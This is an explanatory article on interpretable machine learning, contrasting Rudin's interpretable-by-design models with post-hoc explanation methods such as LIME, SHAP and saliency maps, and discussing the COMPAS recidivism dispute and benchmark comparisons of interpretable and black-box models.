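# Interpretable machine learning: open problems and the case for models that are interpretable by design

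## What makes a model interpretable, and how does that differ from explaining it?

Interpretable machine learning involves studying and building predictive models whose workings people can follow. A model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a prediction. For example, it might use a patient's past illnesses to estimate their chance of stroke, or an applicant's debts to estimate their chance of default. In training, a computer adjusts the formula to fit past cases with known outcomes by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from those outcomes.

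Some trained models fit on an index card, while others contain millions of numbers. Researchers have published many methods for explaining the larger models after training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that where a decision can seriously harm someone, people should instead build a model they can read.

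### One stroke risk, estimated twice

A 75-year-old has just received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the doctor wants to know the chance of a stroke within a year. The patient once had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke", and has no other relevant history. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, trained a model for this question on the insurance records of 12,586 patients, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within the year. Their model is a rule list. The doctor starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits:

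1. Paralysis of one side of the body, and age over 60: 58.9%
2. Cerebrovascular disorder: 47.8%
3. Transient ischaemic attack: 23.8%
4. Blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction: 15.8%
5. Altered state of consciousness, and age over 60: 16.0%
6. Age 70 or under: 4.6%
7. Everyone else: 8.7%

The answer is 23.8%, and the doctor has seen the whole computation. If the mini-stroke was a clerical error, the doctor can skip that line and follow the rest of the list to get 8.7%. The doctor can also see that the list leaves out some factors, such as blood pressure.

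Suppose the hospital had instead trained a neural network on the same records. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. Letham and colleagues had 4,146 drugs and conditions as possible inputs, so a first layer of 100 units would need more than 400,000 weights. The network might also return 24%, but nobody could check that figure by reading the weights. The hospital therefore adds a second program that runs the network on altered copies of the patient's record, measures how the output changes, and reports that the mini-stroke and the patient's age mattered most.

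That report is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the network computes, which the doctor cannot judge from the report alone. The rule list avoids this problem because it is both the account and the computation. Such a model is inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design.

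Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The hospital's neural network is too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is proprietary. Disclosure alone would make a secret rule list understandable, but publishing all 400,000 of the network's weights would not help the doctor understand it.

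### Interpretability as a constraint on form

Rudin gives no all-purpose definition of interpretability, on the ground that it depends on the domain. Usually, though, the builder of an interpretable model restricts its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what specialists already know about the subject. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general task as an optimisation problem:

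minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here F is the family of models under consideration and f is one member of it. The training data consist of n cases, z₁ to zₙ, and the first term is the average loss over them. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow. The constant C sets the trade-off between the loss and the penalty. Every admissible model must satisfy the constraint, even if breaking it would improve accuracy. A hospital might require, for example, that predicted risk never falls as the number of past strokes rises.

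A decision tree is a chart of questions in which each path ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. Suppose a tree's score is its loss, the share of cases it gets wrong, plus C times its penalty, the number of leaves. Lower scores are better. If C is 0.01, each leaf adds as much to the score as one percentage point of error. A ten-leaf tree with 20% error scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and a five-leaf tree with 23% error scores 0.23 + 0.05 = 0.28, so the smaller tree has the better score. If C is halved, the scores become 0.250 and 0.255, and the larger tree is slightly better. Builders can choose C by testing several values on held-out data or by asking users how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler model.

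The right penalty depends on the data. In tabular data like the stroke records, each column, such as age, sex or a past diagnosis, means something by itself. Sparsity, the use of few parts, usually helps there, partly because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Raw data, such as images, sound or free text, consist of parts, such as pixels or words, that predict little individually. An image classifier that used only a handful of pixels would be sparse but unintelligible. For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of a picture with known examples, or that keep separate concepts in separate places in the network. Even for tabular data, the smallest model is not always the best, because people tend to resist very simple accounts of complex matters.

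This definition leaves much to the builder. It covers a spectrum, from models that a person can understand as a whole to models with one light restriction, such as a guarantee that the output rises with a certain input. Rudin and colleagues concede that even a solution to the equation may not be interpretable enough to use. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the underlying difficulty to the lack of a true explanation against which to score a model's interpretability, whereas predictions can be scored against true outcomes.

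### Three meanings of transparency

Part of the trouble is that the word covers several properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers claimed interpretability for their models without saying what they meant by it, and distinguished three notions of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
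- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution.

Lipton observed that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although most people would call the tree interpretable and the network a black box. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million, and would fill thousands of printed pages. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters. Anyone with a pocket calculator can compute its output using nine multiplications, nine additions and a nonlinear step at each hidden unit.

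If simulatability means taking in the entire model, the network is much easier to simulate. If it means following one prediction, the tree needs only 20 comparisons and the two models are close, which is why Lipton suggested measuring total size and the work per prediction separately. The tree is more decomposable because each of its questions is readable as plain text ("diastolic blood pressure over 150"), while a hidden unit combines both inputs into a quantity with no name. Neither does well on algorithmic transparency. The usual tree-growing methods choose questions one at a time from the top and never revise a bad choice, and network training has no general guarantee either, unlike training an ordinary linear model, which adds up weighted inputs.

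The name of a model's family is therefore not enough to judge whether it is interpretable. Molnar and colleagues make the same point about linear models with hundreds of variables, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's three notions, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Which notion matters depends on the reader. A doctor at the bedside needs to run the model, whereas an auditor may only need to check a large one piece by piece. Checking this way can mislead, because each weight in a linear model has a clear meaning only alongside the others. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

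### Five principles

Rudin and colleagues condense their position into five principles, which in plain words are these:

1. An interpretable model obeys constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand, and the constraints can differ greatly between domains.
2. Interpretability does not create trust. It allows people to decide whether to trust a model, and they may decide not to.
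3. Nobody should assume that interpretability costs accuracy. Often it improves accuracy.
4. Builders should expect to revise their measures of performance and of interpretability repeatedly as the work proceeds.
5. For high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model if possible, in preference to a black box with explanations.

These claims are of different types. The statement about constraints is a definition. The advice to keep revising comes from practice, in which the team builds many interpretable models for a problem, asks specialists to choose among them, and uses the specialists' reasons to sharpen the definition. The claim about accuracy is empirical, and others dispute it. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, agree that an interpretable model is preferable where one performs well, but they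 read the large benchmarks as showing that black boxes perform better on average. The recommendation for high-stakes decisions rests on the accuracy claim and on the charge that post-hoc explanations mislead. Its qualifier "if possible" matters because it leaves open how hard a builder must look for an interpretable model before giving up.

The recommendation comes with exceptions. Interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising. It is also not required when a person can check or correct the output afterwards, as in tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan, or when the explanation would be trivial and the model is completely reliable, as with a finding that a mammogram shows no lesion. High reliability alone is not enough, because if a self-driving car's vision system causes a crash, someone will need to know why it failed, even if such failures are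 rare.

### Two research traditions

Readable models are much older than the debate about them. Molnar and colleagues trace them to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century. Morgan and Sonquist published the first decision-tree algorithm in 1963. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were collections of if-then rules. Letham and colleagues note that their rule lists have the same form, but the rules are now learned from data by a computer.

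Expert systems also gave explanations. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for severe infections, cited the rules involved when a user asked how it had reached a conclusion or why it was asking a question. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reasoned in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that specialists would accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. At that stage, explaining a system was nearly the same as reading it, since the explanation consisted of the system's own rules.

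Neural networks separated interpreting a model from explaining it. In the mid-1990s researchers began to extract rules from trained networks, or to fit a decision tree that imitated one. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, drew on medical expert systems when they built explanations into a military simulation. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), their 2004 work was the first to use the abbreviation XAI. Rudin and colleagues date the term to about 2016, which better fits when it became popular than when it was first used. Interest grew quickly from about 2015, a few years after deep neural networks had begun to dominate image recognition. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up an XAI programme in 2015. Research under it ran from 2017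 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021).

DARPA grouped interpretable models and explanations of black boxes together under explainable AI (XAI). Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list three strategies: modifying deep networks to use more explainable features, building interpretable models, and approximating a black box from the outside. Their early example of an interpretable model is the rule-list method of Letham and colleagues. Rudin and colleagues insist that interpretable machine learning is not a subset of XAI, because a builder who chooses an interpretable model has no black box to approximate.

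Usage remains unsettled, and Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, found direct conflicts among the published definitions they collected. The computer scientist Tim Miller equates interpretability with explainability, while Rudin distinguishes them. Lipton counts post-hoc explanation as a form of interpretability and notes that it is the only form human decision-makers can offer, since a doctor who justifies a diagnosis does not reveal how the brain arrived at it. Rudin would call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

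The choice of words could have practical effects. If a regulator required lenders to use "interpretable" models, a neural network with an explanation attached might qualify under Miller's usage but would not under Rudin's.

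## What goes wrong when a black box is explained after the fact?

A regulator who accepts a neural network with an explanation attached relies on the program that produced the explanation. The best-known programs compute different things. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs, SHAP divides a prediction among the input variables, and saliency maps mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output.

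### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Suppose a black box has labelled a message as being about atheism. LIME explains that one prediction in four steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the message, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
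3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few words, perhaps ten, to the weighted outputs, and report the weight it gives each word.

The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the black box. LIME fits it by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's output and π(z) is the copy's weight. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

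The surrogate only has to match the black box near the case being explained, and the user decides what counts as near. Suppose a network's estimate of stroke risk is flat up to age 70 and then jumps. For a 68-year-old, a surrogate fitted to ages 67 to 69 would give age no weight, but one fitted to ages 58 to 78 would give it a large weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling.

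Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The players are the variables, and *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the payout as the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

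Take a network with two inputs, a past mini-stroke and the patient's age. Its average output over all patients is 10%, and its output for this patient is 24%. If the program fixes only the mini-stroke at this patient's value and averages over other patients' ages, the output is 20%. If it fixes only the age, the output is 12%. The credit each variable gets depends on which one the program fixes first:

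| Order | Credit to mini-stroke | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-stroke first | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 24 − 20 = 4 points |
| Age first | 24 − 12 = 12 points | 12 − 10 = 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11 points | 3 points |

The two values add up to 14 percentage points, the whole gap between 10% and 24%. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing the credit has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets no credit, and a variable whose contribution grows never loses credit. The proof does not show that these shares are what a doctor needs to know.

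The calculation also becomes slow, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and twenty variables have more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and that Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation assumes the variables are independent. A program that treats age and dementia as independent will average over 20-year-olds with dementia, who are probably absent from the network's training data.

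A basic saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) illustrates this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). In a deep network the gradient differs between images, so the program computes a new map for each image and colours the pixels with the largest gradient values.

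### Rudin's argument about faithfulness

Rudin argues that an explanation matching everything a black box computes would be equivalent to it, so people could use the explanation instead. The model would then have been interpretable from the start. Any separate explanation worth having must therefore omit or misstate part of what the black box computes.

A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and Rudin argues that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, or the black box. The error rate can also change when the model moves to a new setting. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with a hospital's neural network for half of the patients with a rare condition and for no one else. If 2% of patients have the condition, the surrogate is wrong for 1% of patients. At a specialist clinic where 20% have it, the same surrogate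 is wrong for 10%. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If an explanation is systematically wrong in some region of the data, a shift towards that region will expose the error, even if the explanation's average performance looked good.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions without being faithful to it, because the surrogate may use different variables. For example, a network might estimate risk from age and never receive insurance data. Almost all Americans over 65 have Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, so a surrogate with the rule "has Medicare, therefore high risk" could match most of the network's predictions while giving a false description of how the network computes them.

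This objection is strongest when the person building the surrogate has only a file of past outputs. Someone who can run the black box can change the insurance entry, leave the age alone and see that the output stays the same. LIME works in roughly this way, so it is less prone to the problem than a surrogate fitted to historical records.

Rudin argues that saliency maps leave out too much. They show which part of an image affected the network's output, but not how the network used that part to choose a label. She gives the example of a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

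### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example of an explanation that went wrong is COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used by courts. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), collects answers to 137 questions, partly from defendants and partly from criminal records. It then scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of committing any new crime and, separately, a violent one.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. One analysis in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores that 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014 with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

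In a second analysis, ProPublica tested whether other differences between the groups could account for the scores. It fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to data on 6,172 defendants to predict who received a medium or high score. The inputs were race, sex, age band, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Being black multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.61. For a defendant in the model's reference group, that raises the probability from about 18% to 26%, which is the source of ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

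This regression is a surrogate fitted to past outputs, because ProPublica could not run COMPAS itself. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, replicated the large race effect but argued that it did not show COMPAS uses race. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, and COMPAS depends heavily on age. If the surrogate models the effect of age poorly, some of that effect can appear as an effect of race.

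To estimate the effect of age, they plotted raw scores against age and traced the lowest score at each age. People on that lower edge should have no criminal history, so that only age separates them. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls with age in a straight line, but the edge they traced was bent. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.032 points from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 points after that.

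They then subtracted this curve and tried to predict what remained of the score, with and without race as an input. Including race helped very little, reducing the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506 points in the most accurate of their four methods. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

The critique wrongly describes ProPublica's regression as linear in age. ProPublica's table uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which are still crude. On the reconstructed curve, a 26-year-old scores about 0.7 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, yet ProPublica's model treats them as the same age. The reconstruction is also a post-hoc explanation of a black box, and it rests on assumptions that only the vendor could check. Its builders had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and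 drug use, some of which may be proxies for race or poverty.

ProPublica's finding about error rates does not depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues answer it with a separate argument, showing that a model based on age alone is just as "unfair" by that measure. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, also blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics. The vendor, equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that COMPAS meets a standard called predictive parity, under which a given score should mean the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures come close to that standard: 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend. These rates do not show which variables COMPAS uses.

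Northpointe replied that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken an informal description for a technical one. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply and point out that the "informal description" was an equation. They take the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured. Defendants cannot see the tool's variables and logic, although Northpointe added that every agency using it can.

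#### How many entries, and how many errors?

Rudin also argues that a tool with more than 130 inputs is prone to clerical mistakes. If staff get each entry wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of 130-entry forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and about 37% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they suggest that a 1% error rate could put several errors on almost every form.

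The vendor, equivant, disputes the number of inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 article, it said that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137. The two counts may be compatible, because the published formula for that score has only five terms, three of which summarise many answers. At the illustrative error rate of 1% per entry, the share of forms with an error falls to about 23% with 26 entries, and many errors would not change a score enough to matter.

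Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only afterwards. He could see the wrong entry but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Such mistakes also happen with simple, public formulas. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, the court released the defendant before trial, and he killed a bystander. But a simpler formula has fewer entries that can go wrong, and it makes it easier to work out what an error changed.

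#### A three-rule alternative

Rudin sets COMPAS against a rule list that a computer learned from the Broward County data. A later section describes the algorithm, called CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years as follows:

1. Male and aged 18 to 20: arrest
2. Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences: arrest
3. More than three prior offences: arrest
4. Anyone else: no arrest

According to Rudin, the list's rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS. That is a modest standard, because ProPublica's table implies that COMPAS classified about 65% of defendants correctly, counting medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. These percentages are approximate because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's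 two-year data files. Rudin and colleagues value the list because anyone can see what it computes and criticise it, but they do not recommend that courts adopt it.

COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against explaining complicated models. Rudin notes that its documentation describes a model that would be interpretable if Northpointe published it, and the company has described it as a logistic regression. Outsiders misread COMPAS because they could neither inspect it nor run it. A hospital that owns a neural network can run it as often as it likes, so the argument for replacing that network has to depend on how well explanations perform when the people producing them have full access.

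### Tests with full access

Adebayo and colleagues devised two such tests for saliency maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, in all layers at once, in one layer at a time, or cumulatively from layer to layer, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the learned computation should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize which label went with which image, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They compared maps using the rank correlation of their pixels and two measures of visual structure.

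*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps were largely independent of the network's weights and training data. The maps had still done well on other measures of quality. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture, can produce an equally convincing map without using the network.

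The failures may be partly due to the choice of images. If an image contains one object, even a poor map will tend to outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object for each network and passed the modified test. So the original test is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still misdescribe the computation. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) cites low similarity after randomisation as evidence that its maps show what the model uses.

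Another check is whether different methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which variables mattered most, in what order, and whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction. Data scientists tended to settle these disagreements by rules of thumb. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the stroke example, withholding the mini-stroke lowers the estimate by 12 points, while its Shapley value is 11 points. Both figures are correct, but a user who sees only the label "importance" has no way to choose between them.

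Explanations can also differ because the models do. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula, trained five accurate models on them and computed SHAP values for each. In the true formula, credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies, with average contributions of 25 and 24 points, but the SHAP values for two of the models reversed that order. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found on five public datasets that the SHAP explanations of similarly accurate models varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training cases, and converged as the data grew. Each explanation could still be faithful to its own model, but it would be a mistake to read any one of them as a fact about credit or disease.

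The most general negative result limits what users can infer from an attribution, the share of a prediction assigned to a variable. Suppose a model has one input, blood pressure, and its risk curve is U-shaped. The Shapley value for a patient is then the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. Two patients on opposite sides of the U can both have an accurate value of +5 points, yet lowering blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk of one and raise that of the other. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the value whether a patient's blood pressure should go up or down.

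*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difficulty is widespread. Its theorems cover methods, such as SHAP, that meet two conditions: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For model families as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in a variable would raise the output. A user who knows exactly what to ask can still often find out by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, for example with slightly higher and slightly lower blood pressure.

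All these tests assume that everyone involved is honest. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that people can also manipulate explainers into giving misleading accounts.

### What an imperfect explanation is good for

Two years before Rudin published the same premise, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They aimed instead for explanations that are faithful near one case. They tested their method, LIME, on decision trees and sparse linear models that used at most ten words per product review, so they knew which words the models used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The result shows that a partial explanation can be accurate for the case someone needs explained, though the models tested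 were simple enough to need no explanation.

It also exposes a gap in Rudin's 90% argument. An explanation can be wrong about some patients without being untrustworthy for the one in front of the doctor. The doctor can run both the surrogate and the black box on that patient and see at once whether they disagree. LIME can also report how well its surrogate fits the altered copies around that patient. Neither check can establish that the surrogate agrees for the right reasons, so the argument depends more on the danger of matching predictions with the wrong variables than on the error rate.

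Developers looking for bugs need less assurance than a judge or a doctor. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Knowing which parts of the image the classifier used was enough in this case, because its fault was relying on the background.

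LIME exposed an unplanned fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57% on web pages about the two subjects. Retraining it without many of the misleading words lowered its accuracy to 89% on the newsgroup messages but raised it to 69% on the web pages. The explanations did not have to be right every time, because the developers could check their suspicion on new data. Rudin concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed a similar problem in a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's illness.

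The philosopher Will Fleisher offered a broader defence in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it explains why the pressure of gas in a sealed container rises when heated. Fleisher argued that a surrogate can likewise give real understanding of a black box, even though the two work differently inside.

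The comparison between post hoc explanations and the ideal gas law holds only if the explanation preserves what the user is asking about. Engineers know that the gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, and they don't use it there. Users of LIME or SHAP seldom know when an explanation of their network will fail. A surrogate that replaces a gentle curve with a straight line may be good enough for a developer, but one that attributes a decision to race when the model used age would mislead a court about the point in dispute.

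## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

A hospital could avoid the problems of post-hoc explanation by using an interpretable model from the start. That would be a mistake if the model misjudged many more patients, as many people assume it would. Rudin calls this general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. DARPA's call for proposals for its XAI programme included a chart on which accuracy fell as explainability rose, but Rudin points out that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

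### Three claims about accuracy

People who speak of a trade-off may mean any of these claims:

1. Making a model very small costs accuracy.
2. On a fixed dataset, the best interpretable model is less accurate than the best black box.
3. Over a whole project, in which people inspect and repair the data, a team that insists on interpretable models ends up with worse predictions.

Rudin and colleagues accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in extremely small models. The smallest possible model of stroke risk, for example, has no inputs and would give every patient in the study by Letham and colleagues the same risk, 14%. The loss can also be small, as with the three-rule list that roughly matched COMPAS. But Rudin and colleagues deny that interpretability generally reduces accuracy, either on fixed datasets or over whole projects.

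Their position is consistent because an interpretable model does not have to be tiny. For example, a generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per variable, so a person can plot and check each curve even when there are fifty variables.

One version of the claim about fixed datasets must be true, because a constraint shrinks the set of models the computer can choose from and so can never improve the best possible fit to the training data. A constraint could still improve accuracy on new cases, because a flexible model can also fit accidents of the training data that will not recur. Only experiments can show whether it helps or hurts on new cases, and by how much.

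### The same data for every model

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition using the records of 10,459 homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their houses. FICO asked entrants to train a black-box model that predicted repayment and then to explain the model. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead.

The same records are now part of a public benchmark, *TabArena*. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept the 51 that posed a realistic prediction task and met their other standards. They compared 16 types of model, most with 200 random settings as well as the default. The black boxes included neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The interpretable models included the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that learns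 its curves by boosting and can add joint effects for pairs of variables.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the measure below is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For numerical outcomes, the measure is the typical (root-mean-square) error, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best single type of model |
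|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Consumer credit, 150,000 borrowers | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Medical insurance costs | Error | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,499 (the EBM) |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error (decibels) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |
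| Protein structure | Error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 2.91 |

Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers from the FICO data, each with one who repaid and one who did not, the EBM would put about 799 pairs in the right order and the best black box 801, a difference few lenders would notice. On all three credit datasets, the EBM achieves roughly nine-tenths of the best black box's improvement over the linear model. A very large lender might still profit from the remaining improvement, but would have to weigh that against the difficulty of explaining a black box.

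The gaps are much larger for the two physical datasets. The EBM's typical error is 45% higher than the best model's for protein structure and 80% higher for wing noise, where an engineer would notice an error of 1.9 decibels instead of 1.1. The wing noise gap is probably so large because the noise depends jointly on speed, angle, frequency and other variables, while an EBM normally combines at most two at a time. A sizeable gap can also occur in data about people, as it does in the coupon dataset.

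Across all 51 datasets, the tuned EBM had an Elo rating of 1292, against 1569 for the best model and 919 for the linear model. The difference between two Elo ratings gives the expected share of wins, so the best model should beat the EBM in about 83% of comparisons, and the EBM should beat the linear model in about 90%. Elo ratings ignore the size of each win. On average, the best model on each dataset had 14% less error than the EBM and 31% less than the linear model.

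These results count against part of Rudin's case. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that on tabular data it is often hard even to beat logistic regression, and that neural networks generally have no advantage. In TabArena, the linear models rated lower than an untuned random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the top-rated model was a neural network. On some datasets, logistic regression is still nearly as accurate as the best model. For predicting which blood donors would give again, its AUC was 0.755, against 0.756 for the best model.

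#### Which interpretable model?

The apparent cost of interpretability depends on which interpretable models the experimenters include. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared logistic regression and single decision trees with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, and with their own model, XNNTab. Their measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. These are four of their seven datasets:

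| Task | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Phases of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Income band | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 |

XGBoost is easily the most accurate model on forest cover. It also beats both simple models by a wide margin on gestures, but logistic regression comes close to it on credit risk. XNNTab is almost as accurate as XGBoost on gestures, but it is harder to read than a tree. It is a neural network, and a second network splits its internal activity into separate features. A rule learner then looks for a short description of the cases that activate each feature, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. A typical gesture prediction involves 32 active features, and a typical forest prediction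 involves 115. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that the learner cannot always find one.

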